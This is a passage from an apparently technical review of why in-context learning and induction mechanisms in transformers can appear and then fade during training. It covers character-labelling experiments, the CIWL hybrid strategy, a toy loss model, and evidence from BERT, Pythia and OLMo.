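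This measure tends to overstate similarity, because several heads can match the same head in the other model. Bali and colleagues also found that similarity fell sharply with longer prompts, so short prompts can make two runs look more alike than they are. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that steadily shrinks the weights, made the heads much more consistent between runs. Because the researchers compared only finished models, they could not tell whether AdamW also makes a head more likely to keep its role during training.

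## Mechanisms that appear and later fade

A transformer can lose an ability during training while its predictions on the training data keep improving. The best-studied case is in-context learning in small models that label handwritten characters. These models first learn to read the answer from the prompt and later switch to memorised labels. Researchers have traced the switch to attention heads in the first layer. Language models also lose some in-context abilities, but there is little evidence that they lose the ability to copy repeated text, even though the induction scores of many individual heads fall.

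### What transience requires

An ability is transient if the whole model gains it and later loses it, so neither turnover nor a role change in one head is enough to make an ability transient. A mechanism can fade while the ability remains, if the model starts doing the same task in another way.

Showing that an ability has faded requires a test that the model can pass only by using that ability. On ordinary data, a model can often reach the same answer by reading it from the prompt or by recalling it from training, so its accuracy could stay high even if it switched completely from one strategy to the other.

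### In-context learning that fades while the loss falls

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task designed to separate the two strategies. Each sequence contained eight drawings of characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth drawing (the query) for the model to label. The dataset had 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either find a matching drawing in the prompt and copy its label (in-context learning) or memorise the labels (in-weights learning).

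| Sequences | Drawings in the prompt | Labels | Strategy that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three of the query's character, three of another, two others | Fixed | Either |
| In-context test | Four of the query's character, four of another | 0 or 1, assigned at random | In-context only |
| In-weights test | None of the query's character | Fixed | In-weights only |

Singh and colleagues trained models for up to 50 million steps. In a 12-layer model, accuracy on the in-context test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing, peaked, and then gradually declined. Accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased, and the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so in-context learning had seemed permanent.

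The decline is surprising because every training sequence contained the answer, so the model never had to memorise anything. Singh and colleagues suggest that copying from the prompt is slightly unreliable, since softmax always leaves some attention on the wrong positions. A memorised label avoids this problem, and even small gains in confidence continue to lower the loss.

### What delays or prevents the decline

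The timing depended on the data and on the width of the model:

| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| More layers | No clear trend | About the same |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Slower |
| Moderately uneven character frequencies | Much later | Slow |
| Very uneven character frequencies | No in-context learning | None to observe |

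In the moderately uneven data, the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the most common one. Natural language is similarly uneven and has a large vocabulary. Singh and colleagues think these two properties may be why nobody had reported the effect in large language models.

In-context learning and in-weights learning may compete for space in the residual stream, which would explain why wider models kept in-context learning for longer. In models trained on data that allowed only one of these strategies, extra width consistently improved in-weights learning but not in-context learning. The slower decline of in-context learning in wider models therefore probably comes from weaker competition.

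L2 regularization, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, had the strongest effect. At moderate strength, in-context learning did not decline during the experiment, and in-weights learning faded instead. This suggests the in-context solution needs smaller weights. With too much regularization, in-context learning became transient again and in-weights accuracy stayed near zero. Penalizing only the MLPs or only the image encoder also reduced the decline, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. The memorized labels therefore probably depended mainly on weights outside the attention heads.

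These results come from two runs per setting. The researchers also replaced the drawings with token embeddings from LLaMA language models, and in-context learning faded on all eight datasets they built this way. But the task was still to label items from a short list, not to predict text.

### The strategy that takes over

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in two-layer transformers without MLPs, which are small enough to analyze in detail. They used 12,800 characters and prompts with two labelled drawings. They found that the model ends up with a hybrid strategy, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

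Suppose that character K always has label 7 during training and character M always has label 3. Given the prompt "K 7, M 3, K", in-context learning finds the earlier K and copies the label that follows it. CIWL uses the memorised link between K and 7 to find and copy the 7 in the prompt. Both strategies give 7 here, but if the prompt swaps the labels ("K 3, M 7, K"), in-context learning gives 3 and CIWL still gives 7. Swapped prompts therefore show which strategy dominates.

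Using CIWL, the model picked the correct label from the two in the prompt 98.7% of the time. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the model produced it only 0.08% of the time, even after training was extended to 16 times its original length. The model had therefore memorised the links between characters and labels but could hardly use them unless the correct label was in the prompt.

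The two strategies share their second-layer heads. These heads compare the query with information stored at each label's position, then copy the label that matches best. What changes is the source of that information:

1. In in-context learning, previous-token heads in the first layer write the preceding drawing's identity at the label's position. This is the standard induction circuit.
2. In CIWL, first-layer heads attend from the label to itself. The researchers believe that these heads turn the label into a typical representation of its character, but could not verify this directly.

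This account was tested by combining weights from different checkpoints of the same run. Fixing the first layer and the embeddings at one checkpoint kept the model's later behaviour close to its behaviour at that checkpoint. Replacing the second layer of an earlier checkpoint with the final one made little difference if the checkpoint came after the initial phase change. The switch therefore depends on the first layer.

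In this case, first-layer heads change their role and stop attending to the previous token, and in-context learning fades from the whole model. The second-layer heads hardly change, but they would do worse on an induction test because they no longer receive information about the previous token.

### How the strategies compete and help each other

The shared second layer can explain why in-context learning appears at all if CIWL is better in the long run. When the researchers assigned labels at random in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. On this same task, it learned quickly when they clamped the second layer to the final weights from an ordinary run. In-context learning therefore forms more easily when another strategy is also available.

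Those final weights came from a model that had learned in context, so they might have kept traces of that ability. A repeat of the experiment used second layers from a model trained on data that allowed only CIWL. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences still enabled in-context learning, but earlier and later ones did not. The later layers had probably become too specialized in CIWL.

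Competition between CIWL and in-context learning appeared when models trained only on CIWL data were then trained on ordinary sequences. In-context learning emerged briefly when this further training started from early checkpoints but never when it started from late ones, so it can appear only while CIWL is still incomplete.

CIWL, however, can develop without in-context learning. Preventing first-layer heads from attending to the previous token blocked in-context learning but barely affected CIWL's development.

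The researchers also checked whether certain heads started close to the in-context solution. In the main run, heads 1, 4 and 7 of the first layer acted as previous-token heads. When the researchers trained again from the same starting weights with these three heads turned off throughout, in-context learning still appeared, only slightly later. Other heads could evidently take up the role, so the temporary strategy doesn't depend on a few favourably initialised heads.

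### A mathematical model of the race

The researchers reduced these interactions to four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each with a target marked by a star. The model extends the three-vector model of induction described earlier:

$$L = \Big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\Big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

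The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The terms have these meanings:

- The expression in large brackets is the error of in-context learning. Vector $a$ represents its first-layer part, and $b$ and $c$ represent the second-layer parts that both strategies share.
- The constant $\mu$ is an error that in-context learning can never remove, however well the model learns it.
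- The next factor is the error of CIWL, which uses $d$ in place of $a$. The two errors multiply because a model that has mastered either strategy can do the task.
- The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ at the same time, since first-layer heads can't fully serve both strategies. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of this competition.

A simplified version shows why in-context learning fades. Suppose the model has already learned $b$ and $c$, and let $r$ and $s$ be the fractions of $a$ and $d$ that it has learned. If we scale every product of target vectors to size one and use the researchers' values $\mu = \alpha = 0.1$, the loss becomes

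$$L = \big((1-r)^2 + 0.1\big)(1-s)^2 + 0.1\,r^2s^2$$

| State | $r$ | $s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| In-context learning and half of CIWL | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Both strategies in full | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the simulations, $a$ had 20 entries and $d$ had 160, which made $d$ slower to learn. In-context learning therefore formed first and removed most of the loss. Growth in $d$ could still reduce the remaining loss of 0.1. As $d$ grew, the competition term penalized $a$ more heavily, until $a$ shrank back to zero.

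The researchers built the permanent handicap and the competition into the model by hand, so the transience it shows is not independent evidence. An effect they hadn't planned is more informative: CIWL briefly got worse in the simulation just as in-context learning was nearly complete. They then checked the real transformer's loss and found a similar brief worsening.

### Making in-context learning last

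The equation also suggests that setting $\mu$ to zero would make in-context learning permanent. In-context learning forms first, and it would then bring the loss to zero on its own, leaving no loss to drive the model toward another strategy.

In the character task, a likely source of the handicap is that the drawing in the prompt differs from the query even when both show the same character. When the two drawings were made identical, in-context learning persisted, with accuracy approaching 100% on prompts with swapped labels. 12-layer models with MLPs also showed no sign of a decline after the same change. That result is less decisive, because in-context learning hadn't fully faded in the 12-layer models without the change by the end of the experiment.

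This supports the 2023 suggestion that imperfect matching makes memorisation preferable. Identical drawings make in-context learning itself more accurate, whereas L2 regularization penalizes large weights.

But shared heads can't explain every case, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads. A more general explanation is that a simple rule for using the prompt takes less data to learn than a specialized solution. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a gate chooses between an in-context and an in-weights predictor. In-context learning fades in this model once the memorised answers become the better choice.

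*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) calculates how much data the simple rule needs in a model of text about different topics. The rule predicts each token in proportion to how often it has appeared in the prompt, plus one. With $K$ possible tokens and sequences of length $T$, it becomes worth learning after about

$$N_{\text{icl}} = \frac{K^2}{2T\,G}$$

sequences, where $G$ is the average improvement over guessing uniformly. With 100 possible tokens, sequences of 50 tokens and an improvement of 0.1 nats, this is 1,000 sequences. The rule then lasts until there is enough data to learn the individual topics. While it lasts, the model predicts new topics as well as familiar ones.

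### What this implies for natural text

Literal copying in language models resembles the experiment with identical drawings. When "Zadie" appears twice, both occurrences have the same token, so an induction head can match them exactly. A model also can't memorise which surname follows "Zadie" in a story it has never seen. Both facts suggest that induction should last in language models. In-context strategies are more likely to fade where the model can learn the answer from its training data, as with common facts and a word's usual grammatical role.

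In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) found this kind of decline in models trained on natural text. They studied structural in-context learning, the ability to use a word correctly from its context alone. They tested this by replacing the word's embedding with random numbers, so that the embedding carried no meaning.

Researchers trained a classifier on BERT's internal vectors to tell nouns from adjectives, using three training runs of the model. They then tested it on sentences such as "The gluck is wug", with random embeddings for the invented words. Its accuracy on these sentences rose early in BERT's training and then fell to chance. In sentences with swapped words, such as "The happy is dog", the models increasingly relied on the word itself rather than its position as training continued.

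Part of this decline could come from the classifier. The researchers trained a new one on ordinary words at each checkpoint. As word embeddings came to encode parts of speech, the classifier could rely on them instead of information from the context.

Their test of Pythia 1.4B avoids this problem because it uses the model's own predictions. The model had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are" with Z rather than Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect. But when X was represented by an embedding the model had never seen, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below chance.

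This is good evidence that the model lost an ability, but not that it stopped copying. The wrong answer, Y, followed "All X are" earlier in the prompt, so simple induction would predict it.

In Anand and colleagues' small models, resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps preserved structural in-context learning, because the model could no longer rely on what the embeddings encoded. Regularization did not preserve it. Resetting the embeddings only early in training let the model memorize common words and still handle new ones. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps while replacing about 10% of tokens with random embeddings. Its accuracy on syllogisms with unseen tokens rose from 2% to 92.7%, while its accuracy with ordinary letters fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. The quick recovery suggests that GPT-2 large already had most of the necessary mechanism before fine-tuning.

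### When copying loses influence

A model can also copy less often because it has learned when copying gives the wrong answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented words. A prompt might define the endings "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many", and show that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". Asked for "big many wug", the model should write "wug-or-nak". If it copied the endings of the closest example, it would incorrectly write "wug-or-um".

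Researchers blocked the model's attention to different parts of the prompt in checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Early in training, the ending in the closest example influenced the answer more than the word "many" in the request did. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, "many" came to have more influence, but accuracy didn't exceed chance until about 1.5 to 1.8 trillion tokens.

Over the same interval, the heads that favoured the copied answer lost influence relative to those that favoured the correct one. Anyone measuring only the copying heads would see a decline, even though the model was getting better at using its prompt. The correct answer still requires copying, since "wug", "-or" and "-nak" all come from the prompt.

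The influence of the closest example didn't disappear either. In the seven training runs that ended above chance, it finished at 28% to 56% of its peak. The switch never happened in the Pythia runs that the researchers followed, so it isn't a universal stage of training.

Weaker copying alone doesn't produce the new ability. Yang and colleagues penalised ten copy-favouring heads in a 360-million-parameter model until the heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct word. It learned to do so from training on documents that defined endings and then used them.

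Fine-tuning can also change how much a model copies from its prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that when the examples in the prompt were random or deliberately varied, models copied labels less as fine-tuning went on. Copying remained more common when all the examples resembled the target.

### A falling head score or a lost ability

Scores for individual heads can't show whether induction fades from language models. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a built-in copying mechanism had far fewer induction heads than ordinary models but were better at copying random sequences. Similarly, a few strong heads could replace many weaker ones during training, which would lower the number of induction heads without making the model worse at copying.

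*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* selects the strongest heads again at each checkpoint, so a change in which heads are strongest does not look like a general decline. But this method still measures attention, and only a test of the model's predictions can show whether the ability has survived.

Evidence from that kind of test mostly suggests that the ability survives. Olsson and colleagues measured the gap between loss on early and late tokens, which mainly reflects copying, and found that it stayed almost constant after induction heads formed. Much longer training doesn't seem to remove the ability either. Yang and colleagues altered the internal representation of the request in OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and in four other models that usually gave the correct answer. When the altered request called for a pair of endings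 already in the prompt, the models wrote the right form in 85% to 100% of cases.

The main evidence for a decline is Xu's test with a single repeated pair of random tokens, on which Pythia 1B and OLMoE both got worse during training. These models may still be able to copy and just be less likely to do so after seeing a pair once.
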